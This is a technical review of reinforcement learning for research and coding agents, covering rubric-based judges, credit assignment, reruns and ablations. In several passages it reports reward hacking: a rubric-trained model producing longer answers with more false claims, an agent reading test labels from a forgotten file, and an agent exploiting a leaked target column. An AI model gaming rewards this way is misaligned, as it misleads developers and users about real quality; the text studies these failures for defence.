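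PaperBench's judge agreed with human graders on 83% of leaves, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of the three checkers on 83% of medical criteria before training began. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but accuracy that looks adequate for measuring agents may not be enough when a policy trains against the judge. Many replication requirements also have several parts, such as running a method on every dataset in a table, and a judge can easily pass an agent that completed only some of them.

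A better judge does not help if the rubric leaves something out. With the stronger judge in medicine, the three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher on completeness, 0.85 lower on factual correctness and 2.91 lower on conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight was on criteria for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria for errors or unwanted content. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false.

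PaperBench's leaves also mostly require that something exists, such as an implemented network, a completed run or a recorded score. They do little to detect pointless code or a misleading write-up. Replica's integrity dimension and its emphasis on the paper's central claim should help. Nobody has repeated the experiment of Mahmoud and colleagues with agents that run experiments, so the size of the problem for those agents is unknown.

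Developers have several partial remedies:

- *Drop criteria at random.* *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each update, the same part for every answer in a group so that rewards stay comparable. Removing 30% to 50% worked best and made the reward harder to exploit.
- *Repair the rubric first.* *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that most countermeasures act during training and leave the defects in place, and it fixes defects before training starts.
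- *Stop in time.* Mahmoud and colleagues compare how probable the policy finds good answers with and without the rubric in its prompt. The gap stops closing at about the point where real progress ends, so a developer can detect that point without paying for a panel of judges.

Repairing a rubric is hard if a language model has to find the defects. Aich and colleagues planted known faults in good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name each one. It was right 57% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A simple classifier reached 75% on the damaged rubrics, but it could compare them with measurements of the originals, which a developer usually lacks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that rubrics written by language models are consistent within one model but differ considerably between models, and that a rubric below a certain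 quality does more harm than having none. A reward like Replica's therefore depends on which model wrote the rubrics. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, describe their study as the first systematic test of model-written rubrics for replicating papers, so most developers who have relied on such rubrics did so before they had been systematically tested.

### Is judging in hindsight harder to game?

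Falck and colleagues argue that an agent has less to exploit when a judge reviews the whole episode afterward than when a scoring program computes the reward. A developer has to write the scoring program in advance, and it then stays fixed, whereas the judge can detect a trick that nobody foresaw. If an agent reads the test labels from a forgotten file, a program that computes accuracy will give it a perfect score, but a judge with the trajectory may detect the file access and mark the episode down for integrity.

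This is a real advantage, but the target changes less than the argument implies. The five dimensions and the judging model stay the same throughout a stage of training, and each task has its own rubric. Over 659 updates with ten tasks each, Faraday saw each training task about 27 times and made eight attempts each time, which gave it many chances to learn what the judge rewards. Hiding the rubric doesn't prevent this, because reinforcement learning needs only the scores. The policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained never saw their rubrics either.

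A persuasive write-up can't change a validation loss computed by a scoring program, as it might a judge's score, though the program may measure the wrong thing. For tasks with a trustworthy metric, a developer can use the program to set the reward for the result and the judge only to check how the agent got it. Replications often have no such metric. For those, the developer could regularly have judges from other companies and a few experts grade a random sample of recent episodes, and stop training or change the rubric when the training judge's scores keep rising but the other graders' scores don't.

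## Dividing one final reward among many decisions without rerunning anything

Suppose an agent working on the road-damage task lowers the learning rate on turn 3, and its classifier improves. On turn 12 it rewrites the code that loads the test images and introduces a bug that attaches each prediction to the wrong image. The final macro-F1 is 0.15, while the group's mean is 0.43. GRPO gives every token in the episode the same negative advantage, so the update discourages the lower learning rate along with the bug.

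Other episodes will use the lower learning rate without the bug and score well, so the updates for the learning rate will average out to the right direction over enough episodes. The number of episodes needed depends on how many other decisions share the reward.

### How much noise the other decisions add

Suppose an episode has $T$ independent decisions, and decision $t$ moves the final reward by $x_t$ from its average. Let $g_t$ be the gradient term for that decision, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. With the average reward as the baseline, the update for decision $t$ is

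$$g_t \sum_{s=1}^{T} x_s \;=\; g_t x_t \;+\; g_t \sum_{s \neq t} x_s$$

The term $g_t x_t$ is the signal, because it depends only on the decision itself. The other term averages zero, but if each decision's contribution has variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of this term is

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t^2]\,(T-1)\,\sigma^2$$

The noise variance therefore grows in proportion to the number of other decisions. For example, if each decision is a 50/50 choice between an option that adds one point to the score and one that subtracts one point, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T-1}$ times the signal, and it takes $4(T-1)$ episodes to bring the standard error down to half the signal.

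| Decisions sharing the reward | Noise relative to signal | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 16 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 76 |
| 101 | 10.0 | 400 |

An ordinary Kaggle-derived episode takes 1.09 GPU-hours, so running 76 of them takes 83 GPU-hours and gives modest certainty about the decisions in one task.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is about 100 times worse with 100 turns than with one. This agrees with the variance in the example. But the survey warns that no fixed multiplier holds in general, because real decisions affect one another and a few of them may determine most of the result.

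A developer can try to reduce this noise by estimating each decision's contribution from the trajectory, but the estimates may add a systematic error.

### Predicting the final score along the way

A *value function* is a model that predicts the final reward from the trajectory so far. The trainer can credit each decision with the change in the prediction:

$$A_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

At the end of the episode, the measured reward replaces the prediction. In the example with the data bug, an accurate value function might give these numbers:

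| Point in the episode | Predicted macro-F1 | Credit for the latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.43 | – |
| After the learning-rate change | 0.50 | +0.07 |
| After the data bug | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| After submission | 0.15 (measured) | 0.00 |

The learning-rate change now gets positive credit, and the credits still add up to the reward minus the starting prediction. But the credit goes to the right decisions only if the value function detects the bug. If it doesn't, its prediction stays at 0.50 until the score arrives, and submitting, which did no harm, gets the −0.35.

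A value function usually has to learn from finished episodes, which a developer with slow experiments lacks. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested one on a team of two language-model agents that solve mathematics problems, where one agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution. The researchers sampled alternative messages at the same point and had the team continue from each one 16 times to get a reference ranking. The value function's ranking had a correlation of only 0.29 with the reference. Their own method, C3, has the team continue only four times from each message, and its ranking reached 0.69. The correlation between two independent references was 0.73.

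Results from training are mixed. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, list success rates on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO with a value function solved more tasks than GRPO (80.4% against 77.6%), but with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it solved fewer (54.4% against 72.8%).

The prediction becomes easier if the value function has information the agent lacks. SWEET-RL, a method Zhang describes, gives the value function the correct answer and the rest of the trajectory during training. In a machine-learning task, a value function with access to the test labels could detect the misplaced predictions as soon as the agent wrote them to a file.

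### Asking a judge which turns mattered

A judge can look for the bug in the finished trajectory without any training of its own. Falck and colleagues use this approach for Faraday, their replication agent. The judge that scores an episode also gives each turn $k$ a raw weight $u_k$ for its share of the credit. The trainer rescales these weights to

$$w_k = u_k\,\frac{\sum_j n_j}{\sum_j u_j n_j}$$

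where $n_k$ is the number of tokens in turn $k$. The token-weighted total $\sum_k w_k n_k$ then equals the number of tokens, just as it would if every weight were 1. The trainer averages each turn's weight over three independent judgments, which leaves that total unchanged, and multiplies the advantage of every token in the turn by the average.

For example, suppose all three judgments give the raw weights below to a short failed episode with an advantage of −1.

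| Turn | Tokens | Raw weight | Rescaled weight | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the learning rate | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Introduces the data bug | 300 | 6 | 1.50 | −1.50 |
| Submits | 100 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

The learning-rate turn is still penalized, but only a quarter as much as before. Positive weights can change the size of an advantage but not its sign, so they can't give positive credit to a good decision in a failed episode or negative credit to a mistake in a successful one.

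The weights can also bias the policy, because the judge knows how the episode ended. Suppose delegating work to the coding tool makes no difference to success, and half of all episodes succeed. If the judge gives delegating turns a weight of 1.5 in failures and 0.5 in successes, their average update is negative:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1)(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1)(1.5) = -0.5$$

If the judge treats other kinds of turn evenly, the policy learns to delegate less for no good reason.

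Over 577,585 turns of Faraday's training, the judge gave most of the credit to the early and middle parts of episodes, and extra weight to turns that delegated to the coding tool. Both patterns are plausible, since the main design choices come early and the tool does most of the programming. But the judge and the coding tool both run on GPT-5.5, so the extra weight may reflect a bias toward that model's work. Falck and colleagues did not compare the weights with measured effects.

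They did test whether the weights help training. Starting from a late checkpoint, they continued training either with the weights or with uniform credit. The average reward rose steadily with the weights but collapsed after about 50 updates with uniform credit. Around the time of that collapse, the randomness of the policy's output rose sharply and then collapsed too, while the policy that generated the episodes and the one being updated became very different.

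The comparison appears to rest on one run of each kind. Faraday had trained on uniform credit for its first 489 updates, so uniform credit does not always cause a collapse. More importantly, the test does not show that the judge identified the right turns. Giving the turns random weights with the same total would be a useful control. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026), which trains models for conversations with users, includes such a control and also tests a judge's weights.

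Judge weights worked for Faraday, but they have failed in at least one other case. Falck and colleagues mention that *TIPS* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported negative results with turn weights from a judge for models that use search. They call that scheme similar in spirit but different in formulation, and do not discuss why it failed.

### Checking how likely an action looks in hindsight

Hindsight methods compare how likely an action was when the agent took it with how likely it looks once the outcome is known. For a task that ends in success or failure, Bayes' rule gives

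$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{\pi(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

If agents in a given situation choose a low learning rate in 30% of all attempts but in 45% of successful ones, the ratio is 1.5, so success is 1.5 times as likely after that choice as it is on average.

Counting would require many episodes that pass through the same situation. In HCAPO, Tan and colleagues instead have the language model estimate the probability. They add the successful outcome to the prompt and score each action the agent took by the probability the model assigns to it. This step takes only 8.3% of training time because the model generates no new text. The trainer divides each action's score by the average score in the episode, limits the result to a fixed range, and multiplies the reward by it. It then adds the resulting step-level advantage to the ordinary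 GRPO advantage.

This calculation leaves out half of the ratio because HCAPO never scores the action in its original context, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026) point out in *RELACE*. A routine action that was always likely can therefore get more credit than an unusual one that changed the outcome. RELACE scores each action in both contexts and divides the ratio of the two scores by the episode's average ratio. The probabilities below are invented.

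| Action | Probability before | Probability after | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import a standard library | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 0.50 |
| Remove the blur | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 1.50 |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO nevertheless achieved higher success rates than GRPO, with 91.4% against 77.6% on ALFWorld and 73.8% against 66.1% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same situation in different episodes, reached 90.8% and 72.8%. It depends on situations recurring, which they often do in a simulated house, but two research agents rarely have identical files and logs after the first few turns.

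With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE reached 96.4% on ALFWorld, compared with 87.0% for HCAPO. RELACE also compares actions from matching situations, as GiGPO does, so the gain may not come from the corrected ratio.

Both methods multiply the reward by the hindsight weight, so the weights have no effect when an episode's reward is zero. If the bug had caused a crash that earned 0, the methods could not have distinguished the learning-rate choice from the bug. They also assume that the model can work out from an outcome which actions led to it. This is fairly easy when the outcome is a heated potato in the right place, but much harder when it is a macro-F1 of 0.68, which many different choices could have produced. Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that their weights measure relevance in retrospect, not causal contribution.

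### Imagining the alternative

A developer can also ask a language model to predict the score if the agent had kept the default learning rate. The credit for changing the learning rate is then the measured score minus the predicted one. Nobody ran the experiment with the default rate, so the predicted score can have the same errors and bias against unusual ideas as other language-model predictions.

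Zhang warns that such an estimate describes the model's predictions, and that a developer should check it against runs restarted from the same state before presenting it as a measured effect. C3 avoids the problem by running the rest of the episode after each alternative.

More careful reading cannot always make up for the missing run. Zhang proves that a text log can leave even the sign of a decision's effect undetermined. Suppose an agent uses data loader A on old machines and loader B on new ones, because of a setting that the log does not record. Every run succeeds. Two explanations fit:

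- Loader A works on every machine, and loader B works only on new ones.
- Loader B works on every machine, and loader A works only on old ones.

If half the machines are old, using B everywhere instead of A would lower the success rate by 50 percentage points under one explanation and raise it by 50 under the other. The logs are the same under both explanations, so no judge, value function or hindsight score that uses only the logs can distinguish between them. Research code depends on many things that may be missing from a log, such as library versions, cached files and the state of a shared server.

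### Running more episodes instead

Pu and colleagues, who trained the AppWorld agent, argue that a developer who runs enough attempts per task doesn't need step-level credit. They think denser rewards mostly compensate for too few attempts per task. Training with a pass-or-fail reward and 32 attempts per task raised their agent's success rate on new tasks from 22.8% to 79.5%. The agent reached 86.9% when allowed more turns at test time, and took first place on the benchmark's public leaderboard in February 2026. Four agents trained with finer-grained credit scored between 46% and 73%, though all of them started from different models.

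The team then retrained the agent several times, changing one part of the method each time.

| Change | Success rate on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5% |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 77.7% |
| No penalty for moving away from the original model | 72.5% |
| 8 attempts per task instead of 32 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 62.1% |

Cutting the group from 32 attempts to 8 lowered performance by 16.4 points. The number of updates stayed the same, so the smaller run also had only a quarter of the episodes, and the drop could come from fewer attempts per task or from less training data. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and call a comparison with equal compute the most important open check on their central claim. They also trained each version only once.

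The study also did not add step-level credit to the version with 32 attempts. It shows that an outcome reward can be enough on AppWorld, but step-level credit might still have improved the result or made it possible with fewer episodes.

In the other rows, removing the penalty or updating twice on each batch made the AppWorld policy's output much less varied. Faraday's output also lost its variety when training collapsed. Faraday's trainer used groups of eight and accepted episodes that were several updates old. Larger groups and fresher episodes might also have stabilised it, without any turn weights.

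Pu and colleagues limit their claim to tasks with an automatic check of success, and exclude open-ended research. Compute is also an obstacle, even for research tasks that have a reliable score. Their 259,200 episodes would take about 280,000 GPU-hours on ordinary Kaggle-derived tasks, and about 860,000 if each episode took as much compute as testing a nanoGPT idea. The 2,690 GPU-hours they used would be enough to test about 800 nanoGPT ideas, or 25 groups of 32, but just one of their updates used 90 groups. The approach is more realistic on the tiny tasks of Zhou and colleagues, where the same number of episodes would take about 21,000 GPU-hours.

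Three judgments like Faraday's, at up to ten minutes each on a seventh of a GPU, take at most 0.07 GPU-hours, not counting the judge's tokens. That is seven times the compute used by an AppWorld episode but only 2% of the compute needed to test a nanoGPT idea. Turn weights are therefore worth trying on compute-heavy experiments even if they reduce the number of episodes needed by only a few percent.

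Whether they reduce it depends on their bias. Take the earlier example with 20 decisions, and measure errors in units of the signal. After $N$ episodes, uniform credit has an expected squared error of $19/N$. Suppose a judge's weights cut the noise variance from 19 to 4 but introduce a bias of 0.5. The squared errors are then equal when

$$\frac{19}{N} = 0.5^2 + \frac{4}{N}$$

which gives $N = 60$. With fewer episodes the judge's credit is more accurate, and with more episodes uniform credit is. Sixty episodes take 0.6 GPU-hours at AppWorld's price and 200 at nanoGPT's. A developer with cheap episodes can easily pass the break-even point and should probably leave the reward undivided. One with expensive episodes may never reach it, and has more reason to accept a biased estimate, provided that the bias is no larger than assumed.

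## Rerunning an experiment with one decision changed

A developer who can't tell from the trajectory which decision mattered can change one and measure the effect. The two ways to do this can give different results.

Suppose an agent working on the road-damage task removes the blur from the images on turn 5 and ends with a macro-F1 of 0.68. The developer can restore the agent's files and history to the start of turn 5, make it do something else and let it continue. Perhaps it trains on the blurred images, notices the errors, removes the blur on turn 9 and scores 0.66. By this measure, removing the blur on turn 5 added 0.02 to the score. The developer can also do an *ablation*, which here means deleting the blur-removal code from the final program and rerunning it. If that scores 0.50, removing the blur added 0.18.

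Both numbers are correct. The restored episode measures how much a choice changed the result when the agent could still repair the damage, while the ablation measures how much a piece of code contributes to the finished program. A policy-gradient update needs the value from the restored episode, because the advantage depends on the reward the policy would go on to get. An ablation also can't measure the value of a decision that left no code behind. If the agent discovered the blur by opening a few images on turn 2, that step doesn't appear in the final program, but the agent might never have removed the blur without it.

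Chen and colleagues, who developed C3, analyse a further drawback of deletion in teams of agents. Deleting an agent's message instead of replacing it gives the agents downstream input that they would never normally see. This shifts the credit of every alternative at that decision by the same amount, and more reruns don't reduce the shift. The alternatives therefore stay in the right order, but comparisons between different decisions become unreliable. Code has a similar problem, because the learning rate in the final program may suit sharp images and be wrong for blurred ones.

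### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, used restored episodes to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair software. An episode earns 1 if the final code passes a set of hidden tests and 0 otherwise. Their method, CRR, works like this:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and the tests grade each one.
2. In each attempt, the trainer picks up to four decisions. It considers only those where the policy was fairly uncertain, and ranks them by $H_t(1 + 0.6\,c_t)$. Here $H_t$ is the policy's uncertainty about the action, and $c_t$ is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running a focused test, 0.75 for a shell command and 1 for an edit.
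3. For each chosen decision, the trainer restores the code and the conversation to the moment before it.
4. The policy samples a different action there and continues to the end of the episode.
5. The tests grade this branch, and the difference in reward becomes the advantage of the original action:

$$A_t = R(\tau) - R(\tilde\tau_t)$$

where $\tau$ is the original episode and $\tilde\tau_t$ the branch. All other actions get the reward minus the group mean. The trainer updates the policy only on the original episodes and uses the branches only to score them.

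In one case, the agent fixed a bug but made a typo in an error message on turn 6, and the tests failed. In the branch, the agent wrote the message correctly and the tests passed, so the original edit got an advantage of −1. With only one branch per decision, such a result can also be due to luck, since the agent might have later made a different mistake in either version.

After 24,000 episodes, the model trained with CRR solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. A model trained with GRPO on the same number of episodes solved 36.4%. CRR used 321 H100-hours and GRPO 188, a difference due entirely to the branches. Li and colleagues therefore kept training the GRPO model until both had used eight H100s for 40 hours. It completed 37,824 episodes but reached only 36.7%. The comparison at 40 hours favours CRR because GRPO had nearly levelled off by then,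 but CRR was already ahead after ten hours, by 37.2% to 34.6%.

To test whether the gain came from the extra exploration instead of the credit, the team ran another trainer that used the same kind of branches to replace an original episode whenever a branch scored higher. With 48 H100-hours per run, this trainer reached 34.4%, compared with 33.3% for GRPO and 36.2% for CRR. Using the branches for credit was therefore more effective than using them to find better episodes.

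CRR's lead over GRPO depends on branches using little compute. When the team artificially doubled the compute needed for restoring and replaying, the lead fell from 2.8 points to 1.4, and when they quadrupled it, the lead disappeared, though each setting had only one run. The team's fitted compute estimates imply that branches used 0.6 times as much compute as the rest of the episode without the artificial increase, 1.3 times when doubled and 2.6 times when quadrupled. The break-even point was therefore between 1.3 and 2.6 times.

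Restoring also has to be reliable. Before training, Li and colleagues ran the correct solution to every task three times and dropped the 7% to 9% of tasks whose test results changed. Few machine-learning tasks would pass this check, because two training runs of the same program rarely give exactly the same score. In the survey of credit assignment, Zhang recommends repeating nominally identical branches to measure how much they differ. A developer can then ignore differences no larger than this noise.

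### Averaging several continuations

CRR compares one outcome with one other outcome, so its advantages are noisy. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, instead estimate how promising each situation is by having the policy continue from it $K$ times and averaging the rewards:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k$$

A step's credit is the change in this average, as with a value function, but the trainer measures the value instead of predicting it. The result is unbiased even with one continuation, and more continuations make it less noisy. Another difference is that CRR excludes the original action from the alternatives it compares that action with, while the average in VinePPO includes it. If the policy takes an action with probability $p$, the VinePPO credit is on average $1-p$ times the CRR credit. The difference is small for a long edit, since any exact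 wording is improbable, but can be large for a short command.

Kazemnejad and colleagues used VinePPO to train models on mathematics problems, with $K = 9$ continuations per situation. Each update took up to five times as long as PPO's for a small model and twice as long for a larger one. But each update was also more useful, so the small model matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time PPO took, and the larger one in about two-thirds. Accuracy rose when they increased $K$ from 1 to 3 and then to 9.

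In mathematics, restoring a situation only requires giving the model the same text again, and a continuation takes seconds. On ordinary Kaggle-derived tasks, the same method would take about 98 GPU-hours to assign credit within a single episode. That assumes nine continuations from each of 20 turns, each about half an episode long, for a total of 90 extra episodes.

### Same noise, different decision

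Two continuations differ partly because of the changed decision and partly because the model samples its later tokens at random. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) presents TWICE, a method that removes much of the difference due to sampling. It is for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. The search engine and the grader always return the same output for the same input, so the agent's sampling is the only source of randomness.

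A language model can sample a token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. TWICE generates these numbers from a key made of the episode, turn, line and position. In the branch, the agent samples a new action with new random numbers, then reuses the original episode's numbers from the next turn on. If the changed action makes little difference to what follows, the agent tends to write the same text in both versions and get the same reward.

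This is an old technique from simulation called *common random numbers*. If both outcomes have variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$\text{Var}(R - \tilde R) = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Compared with independent continuations, which have a $\rho$ of 0, sharing the noise multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\rho$ and leaves its average unchanged. The measured correlation was 0.57, which cuts the variance to 43%, so one pair with shared noise estimates the difference as precisely as about 2.3 independent pairs. The correlation was highest, at 0.72, for decisions that hardly mattered, where independent continuations would often have differed by chance.

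Surio and colleagues checked the credit by estimating the true advantage of 1,036 decisions, using 128 continuations for each. The table shows how often each method got the sign wrong for decisions with an advantage of at least 0.05 in either direction. It also shows the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | Wrong sign | Average score | Tokens per update relative to GRPO |
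|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.8% | 37.4 | 1.0 |
| CRR | 21.7% | 40.3 | 1.7 |
| VinePPO, two continuations | 18.6% | 40.8 | 3.2 |
| TWICE | 6.9% | 42.7 | 1.7 |

Most of TWICE's lead over CRR comes from shared noise. With independent noise and the rest of TWICE unchanged, the score fell to 41.2. The remaining difference comes largely from how TWICE chooses where to branch.

These agents could search at most four times per question. Surio and colleagues expect the correlation to be lower in long episodes, where small differences accumulate, and say they have not tested research agents that make dozens of tool calls. They also ran a test with an unreliable search engine that replaced each passage with a probability of 0.3. The correlation dropped to 0.36, but TWICE still scored 1.7 points higher than CRR.

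### What fixing the seeds achieves

Training the network adds a second kind of luck to a research agent's reward. A training program starts from random weights, reads the data in a random order and often distorts images at random. The developer can make two runs share these choices by giving them the same seeds, the numbers from which a program generates its random choices. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) highly recommends pairing runs in this way. Pairing requires no extra computation, but *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) notes that it helps only if the paired results are positively correlated. That study demonstrates the benefit in an economic simulation but does not establish how well pairing works for training pipelines.

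For full training runs, the correlation may be close to zero. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes an experiment that kept every seed the same and changed only the last bit of one weight. The results varied about as much as they did with different seeds. Changing the learning rate alters the weights far more, so the two runs soon have little in common apart from the data and the other settings.

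Sharing random choices between two runs makes their results slightly more correlated when training is short. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a test with image classifiers trained for only four epochs. Fixing the data order and the image distortions, but not the initial weights, reduced the variance of test accuracy by 26%, so the accuracies of two such runs would have a correlation of about 0.26. In longer training, varying only the initial weights, the data order or the distortions produced as much variance as varying all three.

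The correlation determines how many reruns a developer needs. To bring the standard error down to half of an effect of size $\Delta$, the number of pairs is

$$n = \frac{8(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If a decision's effect is as large as the noise between runs, measuring it takes eight pairs of runs when the runs in a pair are uncorrelated, six when their correlation is 0.26, and between three and four when it is 0.57. Measuring one decision with eight pairs of nanoGPT runs takes 53 GPU-hours.

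The effects of decisions that apply late in training are easier to measure. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that tiny changes reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge during an early chaotic phase, but that this sensitivity fades quickly. If the agent changed only how the learning rate falls in the last five minutes, the developer can start both versions from a checkpoint saved just before then, so that they share the chaotic phase. The results should be more strongly correlated, and each rerun takes a fifth of the time. However, the comparison applies only to that checkpoint, so a developer who wants a general answer needs to repeat it from several checkpoints.

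### The price for machine-learning experiments

No published training run seems to assign credit by rerunning machine-learning experiments. The evidence comes from agents that repair software or search documents, and from mathematics. The closest case is *Tree Sampling for Reinforcement Learning in Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs* (2026), in which a model designs algorithms. The trainer samples several ideas for a task and several implementations of each idea, then gives the idea and the code separate credit. This would also be useful for research agents, because one failed implementation is weak evidence against the idea.

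The compute needed for reruns is an obstacle. Each nanoGPT idea takes 3.3 GPU-hours to test, so four full reruns for each of the 128 ideas in a round would add about 1,700 GPU-hours to the original 427. The 29,000 GPU-hours used for 68 rounds would then cover fewer than 14. The policy also makes only one decision in such an episode, which is the idea itself, so the reruns would have to be ablations. They could show which parts of an idea helped.

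| Reruns per round of 128 ideas | Minutes per rerun | Added GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Four of every idea, in full | 25 | 1,707 |
| Four of every idea, from a checkpoint at 20 minutes | 5 | 341 |
| Five of every idea, at a tenth of the training time | 2.5 | 213 |
| Four of the best 13 ideas, in full | 25 | 173 |

The checkpoint works only for changes that take effect in the last five minutes, such as averaging the final weights. A run with a new architecture has to start from the beginning. The proxy runs need a fifth rerun because the developer also has to test the complete idea at the smaller size. Proxy runs may also give the wrong value for a change whose benefit takes longer to appear.

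Rerunning only the best ideas introduces a bias. The best of 128 noisy scores are partly due to luck, which a rerun won't repeat, so deleting any part of an idea will seem to make it worse, even if that part did nothing. To avoid this, the developer should compare the ablations with a fresh run of the complete idea instead of its original score.

When an agent works for many turns, branches can start partway through an episode. According to *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a branch from a randomly chosen turn takes about half as much compute as a full episode. Four branches therefore add twice the compute of the original episode, or 2.2 GPU-hours for an ordinary Kaggle-derived one. That is within the range, 1.3 to 2.6 times the compute, where CRR lost its advantage on software tasks. The break-even point may differ for research, but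 a developer would probably have to branch less often or later in the episode.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) notes that branches give almost no signal if they start where the outcome is already settled, since they mostly end the same way. Its method checks the model's predicted answer as it works and branches just before the step where that prediction changes most. The check takes about 1% of the compute of a training step in mathematics and under 5% in programming. After each turn, a research agent could similarly predict its score.

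*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge compare trajectories and pick one stretch that may have decided the outcome. The trainer then runs continuations only from the start and end of that stretch. A wrong choice wastes some reruns, but the credit still comes from measured results.

TWICE includes a rule for dividing a limited budget among reruns. If $\eta$ is the probability that a branch ends differently from the original and $c$ is its cost, the best probability of branching is proportional to $\sqrt{\eta/c}$. A decision that costs a hundred times as much to rerun should get a tenth as many reruns if changing it is equally likely to change the result. The trainer has to divide each measured difference by the probability of branching, or decisions with cheap reruns would get too much weight.

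### When two changes depend on each other

Even without noise, reruns don't determine how to divide credit between changes that interact. Suppose a training program reaches 48% accuracy. Change A alone raises it to 52%, change B alone to 50%, and both together to 60%.

*Leave-one-out* credit is the drop in score when one change is removed from the final program. It gives A 60 − 50 = 10 points and B 60 − 52 = 8 points. These sum to 18, although the total gain is 12. The two changes together add 6 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and leave-one-out credits each change with all 6.

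The *Shapley value* is a change's average contribution over all the orders in which the changes could be added. With two changes, A comes either first or second:

$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(52-48) + (60-50)\big] = 7 \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(50-48) + (60-52)\big] = 5$$

A third option is the ablation analysis of configurations, which researchers use to explain why tuned hyperparameters beat the defaults. It starts from the defaults and switches one setting at a time to its tuned value, choosing whichever helps most each time. In the example, A comes first, so it gets credit for 4 points and B gets the remaining 8.

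| Method | Credit for A | Credit for B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each change on its own | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| One setting at a time | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Leave-one-out can also give too little credit. If A and B each reached 58% alone and 60% together, it would give them 2 points each, and a developer might discard both as nearly useless. Their Shapley values would be 6 points each.

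With $n$ changes, leave-one-out takes $n$ reruns, switching one setting at a time takes up to $n(n+1)/2$, and computing an exact Shapley value requires results for all $2^n$ combinations. For ten changes, that is 10, up to 55, or 1,024 runs. A developer can estimate the Shapley value from a sample of random orders, but each order takes up to ten runs. For the 20 changes that autoresearch found, leave-one-out would take under two hours at five minutes per run, though many of the differences might be smaller than the noise.

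Restoring an episode gives a different value for A, because the agent decides what happens next. Choosing A on an earlier turn is worth 60 − 50 = 10 points if the agent always adds B later, 7 if it adds B half the time, and 4 if it never does. The credit for the same line of code therefore changes as the policy learns. This is appropriate for training, since A is more valuable to an agent that knows how to follow it up, but it makes old measurements unreliable.

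### Ablations as a guide to the next experiment

An agent can use reruns without any training. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2025) describes an agent for Kaggle tasks that ablates its own program to decide what to work on. It writes a script that disables or alters parts of the program one at a time, runs the script and summarises the results. It then picks the block of code that affected the score most, tries four ways to improve that block, and keeps the best if it beats the current program. It runs this cycle four times, with access to its earlier ablations so that it moves on to other blocks.

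On MLE-bench Lite, MLE-STAR won medals on 43.9% of tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 25.8% for AIDE with the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR reached 63.6%. Besides running ablations, the agent searches the web for suitable models and combines several solutions. Without the combining step, its rate with Flash was 37.9%, but there is no comparison that removes only the ablations. Nam and colleagues think the ablations explain why the first refinements help most. They may be right, but first refinements usually help most in any search because the easy improvements are still available.

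An ablation measures what a block of code contributes now, but the agent needs an estimate of what a better version would add. The block with the largest effect doesn't necessarily have the most room for improvement. For example, disabling the step that scales the inputs might ruin a neural network, but if that step is already correct, rewriting it would gain nothing.

Ablations also give credit to code that exploits leaked data. When the team switched off a check for leaks, the agent built features from the column it was supposed to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 0.819 to 0.868, but test accuracy fell from 0.803 to 0.734. An ablation or a restored episode scored on validation accuracy would have rated those features as highly valuable. A developer therefore has to look for leaks before measuring which part of a program deserves credit.
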